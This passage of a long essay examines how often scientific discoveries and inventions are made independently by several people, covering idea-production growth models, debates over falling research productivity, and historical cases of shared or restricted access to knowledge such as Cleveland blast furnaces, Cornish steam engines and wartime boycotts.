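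Warren Hagstrom's survey also found that 63% of respondents had been anticipated at least once in their careers. The rate per project is lower, because a career contains many projects. Clancy estimates it by assuming that respondents were on average halfway through their current project, and so doubles 1.2% to get 2.4%.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein probably have the best data. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and normally have to deposit each finished model in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when a second team had finished the same work before learning of the first team's. The figure for new words is less reliable, because one author may have used a new word in two papers. Clancy guesses that the true rate for new words was also around 2–3%.

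The two lowest rates are harder to interpret. Michaël Bikard's method finds a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full text. We do not know how many of the 29.3 million papers could have qualified. If one in ten did, the rate would be about 0.4%. Bikard was trying to find twin discoveries to study rather than estimate how common they are. He explains in INSEAD Knowledge that the method relies on scientists' willingness to share credit between teams, so it does not work for technology, where the rules for credit are different.

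The patent figure comes from "interference" proceedings. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, and its patent office held these proceedings when two applicants claimed substantially the same invention. The records omit inventors who heard about a rival and gave up, so Clancy also makes a second estimate. Within roughly a decade, examiners had cited about 14% of a large sample of patents when rejecting later applications as not new. At most 57% of such rejections seem to have been serious enough to stop the application, which implies that about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented per decade. Clancy does not rely much on this number, because it misses people who searched the records and stopped, and includes people who copied an invention and hoped to get it past the examiner.

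### If the first discoverer had given up

These are rates of simultaneous discovery. To judge how much one person matters, we would like to know whether somebody else would have made the discovery eventually. Clancy gets a rough answer by supposing that a researcher drops an idea and that the yearly chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2–3%. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is then

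0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 or 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

So the idea has a 54–67% chance of still being undiscovered two decades later. If a project takes two years rather than one, and the 2–3% risk covers both years together, the chance rises to 74–82%. At the much lower rates in the last two rows of the table, almost nothing would be rediscovered within two decades.

Clancy gives two reasons not to take this literally. First, the yearly chance may change. As people fill in the knowledge around a missing idea, the idea might become easier to see, or the field might move on without it. Periods when war or politics kept scientists apart provide some evidence on this, although they show differences in what people chose to study as well as in what they could find.

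Second, the calculation treats all ideas alike. Clancy has better evidence on this point, and it suggests that more important ideas attract more competing researchers. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. Citations might partly reflect the attention that a race attracts, so Hill and Stein also predicted each protein's importance from facts available before anyone started work. The more promising proteins still drew more teams, and the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Hagstrom's more highly cited scientists were also more likely to say that someone had anticipated their work.

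In Clancy's hypothetical example, an important idea with a 10% chance of being discovered each year has a 12% chance of still being undiscovered after 20 years. He concludes that the major ideas in science and technology are fairly sure to be discovered, but that most of the smaller ones that branch from them are not. He worries about ideas whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people are looking for them.

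### Major inventions

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, measured the rate for major inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, kept those from 1800 to 1970, and was left with about 190. For each one he looked for other people who had done at least one of three things:

- described the invention with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, as Julius Lilienfeld did in a 1926 patent application for a kind of transistor;
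- made a serious attempt to build it on a sound basis, as Wilhelm Ostwald did with ammonia synthesis;
- succeeded or nearly succeeded, as Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both did with the jet engine.

Potter found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of the 190 inventions, or 55%, and multiple successes or near-successes for 72, or 38%. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The overall rate did not change much between 1800 and 1970, and electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions had broadly similar rates.

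These rates are far higher than those for ordinary papers and patents, as one would expect if important problems attract more people. But Potter also used a looser definition. He counted a failed attempt at ammonia synthesis towards his 55%, whereas Hill and Stein counted only completed work. He also had to judge which efforts were independent. He left out Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber because Hancock had apparently studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but in many other cases he relied on historians' statements that the inventors worked separately. Even with these generous rules, he found no second effort for 85 of the inventions. That is hard to reconcile with Lemley's "almost all", unless many rival efforts left no record.

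Potter thinks his results count weakly against Clancy's worry about ideas that seem important only in retrospect, because his list includes some inventions of that sort, such as electrical induction, and the rate of multiples is still high. But he does not separate these inventions from the rest, which he says would be difficult. A more basic problem is that a list of historic inventions necessarily omits any important device that everyone missed.

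### What chance alone would produce

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that multiples can appear without any discovery being inevitable. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible discoveries, all within reach, and that 1,000 successful efforts fall on them at random, with nobody aware of anyone else's. The average is one effort per discovery, but the efforts do not spread out evenly. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events coincide, gives the probability of exactly k efforts on one discovery when the mean is m:

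P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries and m = 1, so that each has one discoverer on average. Nobody makes 368 of them, and one person makes each of another 368. Two people make each of 184, three make each of 61, and four or more make each of the remaining 19. So 37% go unmade, 37% are singletons and 26% are multiples, although all of them were equally easy to find. A historian who saw only the 264 multiples could conclude that the discoveries were bound to happen, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries were never made.

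For nearly every possible discovery to be made, the mean would have to be much higher. At m = 5, less than 1% would go unmade, but about 97% of those made would be multiples. In reality, far more than 3% of discoveries are singletons. Merton could reply that once one person publishes a result, the others working on it never finish, and that a discovery nobody makes this year may still be made next year. Simonton's model cannot rule this out, but it does show that even many multiples are not enough to establish inevitability.

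By the same formula, if the measured rate is 2.5% multiples among the discoveries people make, the mean number of efforts per discovery is about 0.05, and 95% of possible discoveries go unmade in the period before news spreads. Potter's 38% would require a mean of about 0.9, which still leaves 41% unmade. These figures assume that every discovery attracts the same average number of efforts, but a few problems seem to have attracted many more. Of the first 43 entries in Ogburn and Thomas's list, which cover astronomy and mathematics, roughly 27 name two discoverers, 10 name three, 3 name four and 3 name five or more. With a mean of one, the formula predicts about 30, 10, 2 or 3, and fewer than 1. The match is good except at the top, where one mathematical entry has seven names.

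In this model, chance affects only discoveries that are already possible, so the model is compatible with Arthur's account of why an invention cannot arrive before its parts. The disagreement is over whether somebody soon puts the parts together once they exist.

### How long inventions wait

One way to study why inventions arrive when they do is to measure the delay between when they became feasible and when they appeared. Potter tried to do this in a second survey in 2026, using Anthropic's AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier. The economist Alex Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) that most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio. Such engines became available around 1880, so the earliest feasible date for an aeroplane was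 the late 1880s. Tabarrok considers the Wright brothers' 1903 flight only slightly later than that.

The aeroplane's delay of about fifteen years is short compared with Gilfillan's 176 years, but still long enough to matter. It is also about what we might expect for a moderately popular problem. At Clancy's rate of 2–3% a year, half of all feasible ideas would still be undiscovered after 23 to 34 years, while at 10% a year, half would be found within seven years.

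Estimates like these depend on correctly dating when an invention became feasible. According to an essay on The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, anyone who claims that an invention could have come earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process, not just the main concept or components, because a minor detail can make the device too weak, unreliable or expensive to be practical. A language model working from published histories could easily miss such a detail and date an invention too early. It could also date one too late, since historians tend to explain why things happened when they did and seldom dwell on the years when nobody tried.

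Whether an invention seems late depends on what counts as a prerequisite. Crawford (2022), who has written about the late arrival of the bicycle, requires a market as well as technical possibility. That is reasonable, but each added condition moves the feasible date closer to the actual one, and with enough conditions no invention would seem late. Ogburn had this problem with the wheel, which he believed people had invented in only one place. Rolling logs and draught animals were not enough to explain this, so he suggested that metals, cutting tools, suitable ground or some urgent need might also have been necessary, and that we say "chance" when we do not know the full conditions. He may have been right, but nobody could show that he was wrong. Such explanations can be tested only if historians fix the list of prerequisites before looking at the date. Tabarrok says that closer study of supposedly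 late inventions often reveals a missing precursor, but that in rare cases people could have made them much earlier.

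## Economists on ideas as a shared input

Economists who study growth ask how fast ideas accumulate in total and how that speed depends on the number of people looking for them, whereas historians mostly ask why a particular invention arrived when it did. Economists can't use their growth models to date the telegraph or the bicycle, but they can use them to ask precisely whether progress could keep up its pace if the number of people looking for ideas stopped growing, which the historical cases leave open.

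### Why numbers matter

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Paul Romer (1990) worked out what follows from ideas being nonrival. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it also doubles the engineering time and gets a 30-megabyte drive, it produces three times as much storage from twice the inputs, which economists call increasing returns.

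The number of users matters because they share the cost of the design. Ten thousand hours of design work comes to six minutes per drive if 100,000 drives are sold and 36 seconds if a million are, so a larger market can pay for more research. The number of researchers matters because everyone can use what each of them finds. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) contrasts computers with spreadsheet software. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Average income therefore depends on the number of computers per person but on the total stock of ideas.

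Romer's model measures scale by human capital, meaning education and training, rather than by population. A country with too little human capital might not grow at all, even if its population is large. Skills, unlike designs, are rival. Teaching a second person to add takes as many resources as teaching the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies.

### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. Romer's version implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the records of industrial countries contradict this, and modified the model. In its usual form, his equation is

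dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists use a substitute such as productivity.
- dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas arrive.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for how productive research is in general.
- λ is the effect of adding researchers. If they sometimes duplicate each other's work, as in multiple discovery, λ is below 1. With λ = 0.75, twice as many researchers produce about 1.7 times as many ideas.
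- φ is the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones. It is an elasticity: 1% more ideas changes each researcher's output by about φ%. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries help, and a negative φ means that they have used up the easier finds.

The equation includes two of the three inputs to invention, many contributors (L) and shared knowledge (A), but has no separate term for the third, prior tools. Romer left machines out of research to keep the algebra manageable, though some later economists measure research by spending, which covers equipment as well as salaries.

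Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ / A^(1 − φ)

The growth rate of ideas stays constant only if the numerator and denominator of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the long-run growth rate of ideas must therefore be λn/(1 − φ), provided φ is below 1. With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and the number of researchers growing 2% a year, ideas grow by 2%/0.5 = 4% a year.

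If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate becomes proportional to 1/√A, so it halves each time the stock of ideas quadruples. If it starts at 4%, it falls to 2% after 50 years, to 1% after another 100 and to 0.5% after another 200. After the first 50 years, the researchers find twice as many ideas per year as they did at the start, but the stock is four times as large, so the new ideas are a smaller percentage of it.

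Other values of φ give very different results. In each row of the table, λ = 1 and ideas start out growing at 4% a year.

| φ | Stock after 50 years, same number of researchers | Growth rate by then | Long-run growth if researchers grow 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Infinite | Infinite | None; it becomes infinite even sooner |
| 1 | 7.4 times the original | 4% | None; it keeps rising |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2% | 4% |
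| 0 | 3 times | 1.3% | 2% |
| −2 | 1.9 times | 0.6% | 0.7% |

When φ is above 1, progress accelerates even if the number of researchers stays fixed, because each discovery raises their productivity by more than it raises the difficulty of growing by another 1%. Cunningham and colleagues use this condition for self-sustaining acceleration, though when they include AI in the equation, its contribution to research adds to φ. No real quantity becomes infinite, so φ could stay above 1 only for a time.

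When φ is exactly 1, a fixed group can sustain the same growth rate forever. Romer used this value, and wrote that unbounded growth was therefore "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose it partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. When φ is below 1, a fixed group continues to make progress, but its percentage growth rate falls.

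In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on population growth, since people cannot indefinitely move into research from other work. Better education cannot sustain growth indefinitely either. If each year of schooling made a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years would make everyone about 2.7 times as productive, but that gain would happen only once. However, other sources can drive growth for a very long time. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of US growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from more education, a rising share of people in research worldwide, and better use of workers' abilities. None of these gains can continue indefinitely, so he thinks growth could slow markedly.

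### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. If φ were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding. They added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. That number rose 18-fold while growth did not speed up, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

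The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents around 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so much of its later research may have had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Weighting each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents reduces the fall to eightfold, while a broader measure gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but this mostly reflects the company's growth, since Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

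For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity fell 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose until the mid-1980s and then fell sharply, so progress in a field can become easier before it becomes harder. Research productivity for cotton yields rose slightly over four decades by one of two measures.

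Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips and about −2.4 for the whole economy. With a fixed number of researchers, growth in chip density would halve each time the transistor count rose 32-fold, while the economy's growth would halve each time productivity rose by a little less than a quarter. Chips showed the weakest diminishing returns of any case Bloom and colleagues measured. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly.

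In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies (2021) object that these results depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues treat one chip idea as a fixed percentage increase in transistors. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold rather than falling 18-fold. The critics also point out that Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life, rather than percentages, because life expectancy tends to rise by similar amounts each decade. Crop yields also rose in a roughly straight line, the critics note, yet Bloom and colleagues measured those in percentages.

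Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their claim is that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They argue that if ever more research produces only linear growth in crop yields, exponential growth would be harder still.

For chips, the two sides describe the same facts. When φ is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more transistors per year than before, but the percentage each one adds is smaller. A value of 0.8 gives both the 18-fold fall and the 64,000-fold rise. So "ideas are getting harder to find" is a misleading summary of the chip results, even though the calculation behind it answers the question about a fixed number of researchers. Neither figure suggests that φ for chips is above 1.

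Guzey and colleagues also try to overturn the percentage result. They start from the narrower, eightfold rise in research, halve it because semiconductors have gained many other uses, divide it by four for a supposed loss of talent to software, and halve it again because the firms have aged. The number of researchers needed would then have fallen by half. But they chose these three divisions to show how uncertain the estimate is, and say they find it implausible that the number needed stayed constant. They also quote a 2018 interview in which Romer accepted Jones's point about diminishing returns.

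Their criticism of the whole-economy estimate is stronger. That estimate relies on total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Recessions, badly run markets and free services such as Wikipedia affect the measure, so −2.4 is a poor estimate of how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research productivity might fall for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas, for example if firms spend more on protecting their existing products.

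The essay *Draft for comment* argues that falling returns to research need not stop growth. In Jones's model, they do so only when research effort no longer grows fast enough to offset them.

### Combinations and the capacity to test them

Arthur holds that inventions are combinations of earlier ones. If so, every new idea can combine with all the old ones, and a decline in research productivity may seem strange. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of n ideas, so 10 ideas make 45 pairs and 100 ideas make 4,950. A hundred ideas also make 161,700 combinations of three.

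In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) modeled growth in which new ideas come from combining pairs of existing ones. If one pair in a hundred is useful and testing costs nothing, a society with 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs and finds about 50 new ideas in the first round, half as many as it started with. A society with 1,000 ideas has 499,500 pairs and finds about 5,000 new ideas, five times as many as it started with. The number of new ideas increases with the square of the existing stock, which would be a φ of about 2 in Jones's equation.

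But somebody has to test the pairs. A laboratory that can test 45 a year would need one year for the pairs from ten ideas and 110 years for the pairs from 100. Even if the number of laboratories grew tenfold along with the ideas, the work would take 11 years. Once there are more promising pairs than anyone can test, discovery speeds up only if testing capacity grows. Adding to the stock of ideas no longer helps, which corresponds to a φ of 0. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth may be the ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not a shortage of possibilities.

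Most pairs of ideas are not worth testing, and researchers do not choose them at random. Someone with good judgement who tests the best 1% of pairs does as well as a hundred people testing all of them, so judgement can partly replace capacity. The extent depends on the field. Leibniz could check a rule for tangents with pen and paper, but a chip designer needs a factory to test a design. According to the abstract of a 2023 paper listed on *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, combination is largely absent from the leading growth models, so Weitzman's argument is better treated as describing a possible limit than a measured one.

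### The burden of knowledge

Ideas may be nonrival, but learning them takes time that people could spend on other work. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before reaching the frontier of a field. People can respond to this burden by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research. Someone who starts work at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of their career. Or people can learn a narrower field, but then inventions that span several fields need a team.

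Benjamin Jones found both responses in data on inventors. As Bloom and colleagues summarise his results, the age at which inventors first patent has risen and research teams have grown. He also found that inventors had become more specialised, meaning they were less likely to switch technical fields between patents. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) studied millions of scientific papers and patents and found that teams had grown in nearly all fields. Work by teams was also cited more than work by individuals, and the gap widened over time.

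Each of these trends has other possible causes. Teams might grow because equipment has become more expensive, because email makes distant collaboration easier, or because laboratories now list as authors people they once thanked in a footnote. People might also study for longer because employers expect more qualifications. The burden of knowledge explains all three trends, which counts in its favour, but that does not show how much of each trend it caused.

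The burden also doesn't have to grow as fast as the stock of ideas, because a good summary or notation can replace a large amount of earlier work. Leibniz's notation did this for some of Barrow's theorems, and students now learn calculus without reading Archimedes, Fermat or Barrow. In Jones's equation, the time needed to learn earlier results lowers φ, while better notation and tools raise it. The growth of teams suggests that simplification has not kept up, at least for one person trying to master several fields.

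### Population and technology

The economist Michael Kremer applied the link between people and ideas to almost all of human history in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that everyone has some chance of inventing something, so technology improves faster when there are more people. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows until it reaches the limit that the available technology can feed. Together these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so a world of 200 million people should grow twice as fast, in percentage terms, as a world of 100 million.

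Estimates of world population roughly fit this pattern until well into the twentieth century, when families in richer countries began having fewer children. But the estimates for early periods are little better than guesses. A more basic objection is that population and technology cause each other. Better farming feeds more people, so populous societies would tend to have better technology even if the extra people never invented anything. Kremer's model includes this effect, but a correlation between population and technology isn't enough to determine how strongly each affects the other.

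Kremer had better evidence from places that lost contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and from one another. The larger regions presumably started with more people, and by about 1500 they tended to have more advanced technology and denser populations. Later technology cannot have caused the size of a continent, so this partly answers the objection. But the comparison covers only a handful of places, which also differed in climate, crops and animals suitable for farming. Even a clear result would not show why population size matters. More people might invent more, as Kremer supposed, or they might be better at retaining existing skills, as in a later model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich.

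### Who has the ideas, and how they travel

In Jones's equation, L counts researchers as if they were interchangeable. Bloom and colleagues adjust for differences in ability by giving more weight to better-paid researchers, but pay is a poor guide to what someone contributes. Guzey and colleagues cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about 22% more than the average male graduate. We cannot use the equation to determine whether a hundred ordinary engineers could have replaced him. If they could not, progress depends less on the number of researchers and more on who they are than the equation suggests.

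The equation also has only one stock of ideas, A, and everyone can use all of it. Romer first wrote his model for a researcher with access to part of the stock, then assumed for simplicity that all researchers have free access to the whole. James Gregory and Leibniz each had to rediscover Mādhava's series for π in the 1670s, although under this assumption it had been available to everyone since around 1400. Tacit knowledge fits the assumption even less well, because it spreads only as fast as people can train one another.

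In the earlier example, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the long-run stock of ideas is proportional to the square of the number of researchers. If a research community split into two equal halves that never communicated, each half's stock of ideas would eventually grow at the old rate, but it would be a quarter of what the whole community would have had. Even if the two halves never discovered the same idea, together they would have only half as many ideas as the undivided community.

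For this reason, Jones warns against applying the model to one country at a time. Singapore and Luxembourg do not depend only on ideas from their own researchers, and nobody could predict growth in Kenya, Japan or France from its own population. The equation has no term for how well inventors are connected, so anyone using it has to decide in advance whose work reaches whom.

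## What happens when inventors share or are cut off

New ideas often fail to reach people who could use them, because firms keep secrets and wars interrupt the mail. To find out how much this matters, historians have studied industries in which competitors shared their discoveries. Economists have compared researchers who lost or gained access to other people's work with similar researchers whose access did not change.

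### Blast furnaces in Cleveland

In *Collective invention*, Allen (1983) gave that name to the practice of competing firms improving a technology by openly sharing designs and results. His example was iron smelting in Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. When a firm's new blast furnace design proved cheap to run, the firm told its competitors how it had built the furnace and how well it worked. The next firm to build one copied the change, extended it slightly and shared its own results. According to Nuvolari, in *Collective Inventions*, firms shared this information through papers at engineering societies, technical journals, conversations and visits to one another's works. They normally did not patent what they disclosed.

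In this way furnaces grew from 50 to 80 feet tall, and the air blown into them got hotter, from 600°F to 1,400°F (about 320°C to 760°C). Both changes saved fuel, because rising gases have longer to heat the ore in a taller furnace, and hotter air needs less coke to bring it up to temperature. Nobody spent much on research. Firms were building furnaces anyway, and the whole district could learn from how each new one performed.

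Firms could copy a furnace design that worked without knowing why it worked. Scientific American's *English Improvements in Smelting Iron Ores* reported that Yorkshire furnaces had gone from burning 1.5 to 1.8 tons of coke per ton of iron to burning 0.8 to 1.4 tons in six years. But builders had made the furnaces taller, wider and hotter all at once, and according to the article, it was very difficult to tell which change had saved most of the coke.

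The Cleveland district's iron output rose from 275,000 tons in 1854, 9% of the British total, to 2 million tons in 1873, 30% of the total. The French ironmaster Eugène Schneider told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that secretive districts seldom advanced quickly, whereas in Middlesbrough, at the centre of the Cleveland industry, he had found "everybody telling his neighbour". This was one manufacturer's impression, and Cleveland had its own iron mines, so it might have grown quickly without the sharing.

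### Why rivals might share

Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, explains why Cleveland firms could gain from telling rivals how to cut costs, even though this would normally lead those rivals to cut prices too. No theory could predict how a furnace would perform, so every new design was risky, and pooling results made the next one safer. Better furnaces also raised the value of the local iron mines. Engineers had their own reason to share, because firms hired them one job at a time and publishing results brought them work.

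Bessen and Nuvolari argue in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* that sharing may also cost less than it seems to. Suppose iron costs £10 a ton to make in old furnaces and £7 in new ones, leaving aside the cost of capital. There are too few new furnaces to supply the whole market, so the old ones stay in use and the price stays around £10. A firm with new furnaces then finds a way to cut its cost to £6. If it shares the method with another firm that has new furnaces, the price is still £10 and it still earns £4 a ton. But once new furnaces can supply the whole market, competition brings the price down to £7. The firm then earns £1 a ton if it keeps the improvement to itself and nothing if it shares it.

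Bessen and Nuvolari argue that a firm may share an improvement rather than charge for it because licences are troublesome to negotiate and may bring in very little. In the early 1820s the Boston Manufacturing Company, a Massachusetts cotton firm, charged $15 to license its patented power loom but earned more than $200 a year by using the same loom to make cloth. The company soon stopped selling licences to outsiders, and its mechanic Paul Moody stopped patenting his inventions, which spread quickly through the industry. Between 1819 and 1835 American mills cut the labour needed to weave a yard of coarse cloth from 15.9 minutes to 8.3.

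Drawings were not enough to spread the power loom, because much of the knowledge was tacit. William Gilmour, who designed the version that American mills eventually adopted, could not get his loom to work until a weaver experienced with English looms showed him how.

The model also predicts that sharing will stop when the old technology disappears, and this roughly happened in two of Bessen and Nuvolari's three cases. Power looms had replaced hand weaving of coarse cloth by 1833, and inventors patented all the significant weaving inventions of the 1840s and 1850s. American makers of Bessemer steel, who pooled their patents, exchanged engineers and plans for a decade. They closed the pool to newcomers in 1877, the year their steel first made up more than half of the rail market. However, the steelmakers shared only with firms that paid for a licence, so theirs was a looser kind of collective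 invention than Cleveland's.

### Cornish engines and Watt's patent

The third case is Cornwall, where copper and tin mines needed constant pumping and coal had to come by sea from Wales. Mine owners judged a steam engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. In 1772 the engineer John Smeaton got a duty of about 9.5 million from an engine of Thomas Newcomen's type. Watt's engine, with its separate condenser, first reached 18 million and later 26 million.

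Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged the Cornish mines a third of the money the mines saved on coal compared with using a Newcomen engine. Watt's 1769 patent, which Parliament extended to 1800, covered every engine with a separate condenser. When the Cornish engineer Jonathan Hornblower developed an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders, Boulton and Watt refused to license the condenser to him and persuaded Parliament not to extend Hornblower's patent. They also sued another Cornish engineer, Edward Bull. The courts upheld Watt's patent in 1799, and after it expired the Cornish mines never ordered another engine from Boulton and Watt.

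In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the design, operation and duty of each engine. They wanted everyone to see which designs did best and the engineers to compete. The next year Richard Trevithick put up a high-pressure engine that he did not patent, and other engineers adopted its layout. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, estimated that since 1821 average duty had risen from 28 million to over 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. The improvements had been so small and gradual that he found it hard to say who had made them.

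Investors in Cornwall usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the county. They also remembered Boulton and Watt, so when Arthur Woolf offered the mines a patented engine on similar terms in 1812, most waited for his patent to run out in 1818. Bessen and Nuvolari calculate that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% over the next four decades, even though its engineers led the world during that time.

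Nuvolari concludes that Watt's patent did great harm to innovation in steam power. The best evidence is that Hornblower could not freely develop his engine further, though it eventually performed about as well as Watt's. But Nuvolari also reports that Cornish engines did not improve when the patent expired, and that mine owners, freed from royalties, neglected them for eleven years. If the patent had been the main obstacle, we would expect progress to resume soon after 1800. High-pressure engines also demanded better workmanship than Watt's, and few engineers or foundries in Cornwall could supply it, so some of the later improvements may not have been possible much earlier.

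Even the starting point is uncertain. According to the Lean family's history of the engines, quoted in Grace's Guide, Watt calculated the figure of 26 million, and there was no record of any engine reaching it in practice. If the real figure was nearer 20 million, the improvement by 1821 was much larger than it looks.

The *Reporter*'s own effect is also hard to separate from that of the high-pressure engine, because the two began at almost the same time. The *Reporter* continued until 1904, but average duty slowly declined after the 1850s, when copper mining shrank. Most improvements came with new engines, so published results were of little use when few mines were building any.

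### Sudden changes in access

The Cleveland and Cornwall cases have no comparison group, because we cannot see what the same engineers would have achieved if they had worked in secret. Political upheavals and changes of ownership sometimes provide one.

The First World War divided scientists into two camps, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted those from Germany and the other Central Powers. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, so a difference between them is more likely to come from lost access than from the fighting. The comparison is useful because productive scientists often cite one another, as they explain on VoxEU, so a correlation between reading good work and producing it could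 just reflect membership of the same circle.

After 1914 the scientists who had relied on foreign work became less productive relative to the others. They introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer of their new terms turned up later in patents. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger report that these scientists' output of research that earned a Nobel nomination also fell sharply. Losing the very best work seems to have done much more damage than losing very good work, since productivity fell twice as much for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

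Two studies in biology concern access to particular materials or data. *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, by Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern, found that an effective biological resource centre increased the later research that built on a discovery. MIT News describes these centres as "living libraries" that keep research materials and supply them to other scientists. Important materials are more likely to end up in a centre, so counting the research that uses them would overstate the centres' effect. Furman and Stern therefore used cases where collections moved between institutions for unrelated reasons, and compared changes over time with those for similar materials that stayed put. In an invented example, if citations to papers on the moved materials rose from 10 a year to 15, while citations to similar papers on the other materials rose from 10 to 12, the move would account for three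 of the five extra citations.

A private firm, Celera, competed with the public Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. Celera held rights over the genes it sequenced first until the public project sequenced them again, which took up to two years. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) compared these genes with others that had been public from the beginning and found 20–30% less later research and product development on the Celera genes. The shortfall persisted after the genes became public.

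The end of the Soviet Union, by contrast, increased contact between Soviet and Western mathematicians, who had previously had little, according to Harvard Gazette's *After the Cold War*. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (NBER, 2012) reports that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians then emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States. The paper found that Americans who worked on the same topics as the Soviets did worse than colleagues in other topics, although they should have gained most if contact speeds up discovery. They published less, were less likely to write an outstanding paper, and more often moved to a lower-ranked institution or stopped publishing.

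The Americans already there produced less in total, and the newcomers' work filled the gap. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the "mathematics pie" had become much bigger. Any number of mathematicians can use the same theorem, but they compete for university posts and journal pages. The émigrés brought both new ideas and new competition, and the study measures their combined effect, so it is weak evidence against sharing ideas. It is better evidence that adding contributors achieves little if the number of places for them stays fixed.

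### Slower progress or different topics

Cutting researchers off from one another could slow them down, because they would no longer see results they might have built on. It could also send them in different directions. Each group might then discover as much as before, but about other things.

Some evidence suggests that research communities diverge when they are cut off from each other. After 1914 scientists cited recent foreign work less often, and Iaria and colleagues compared the wording of paper titles statistically and found that titles from the two sides in the war became less alike. Borjas and Doran could make their comparison only because Soviet mathematicians had concentrated on some topics more than others. But the war also changed what governments wanted from scientists, and the Soviet specialities might have developed even with open borders. The case of British mathematicians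 after Newton is no clearer, since they kept their own notation but still read Continental work.

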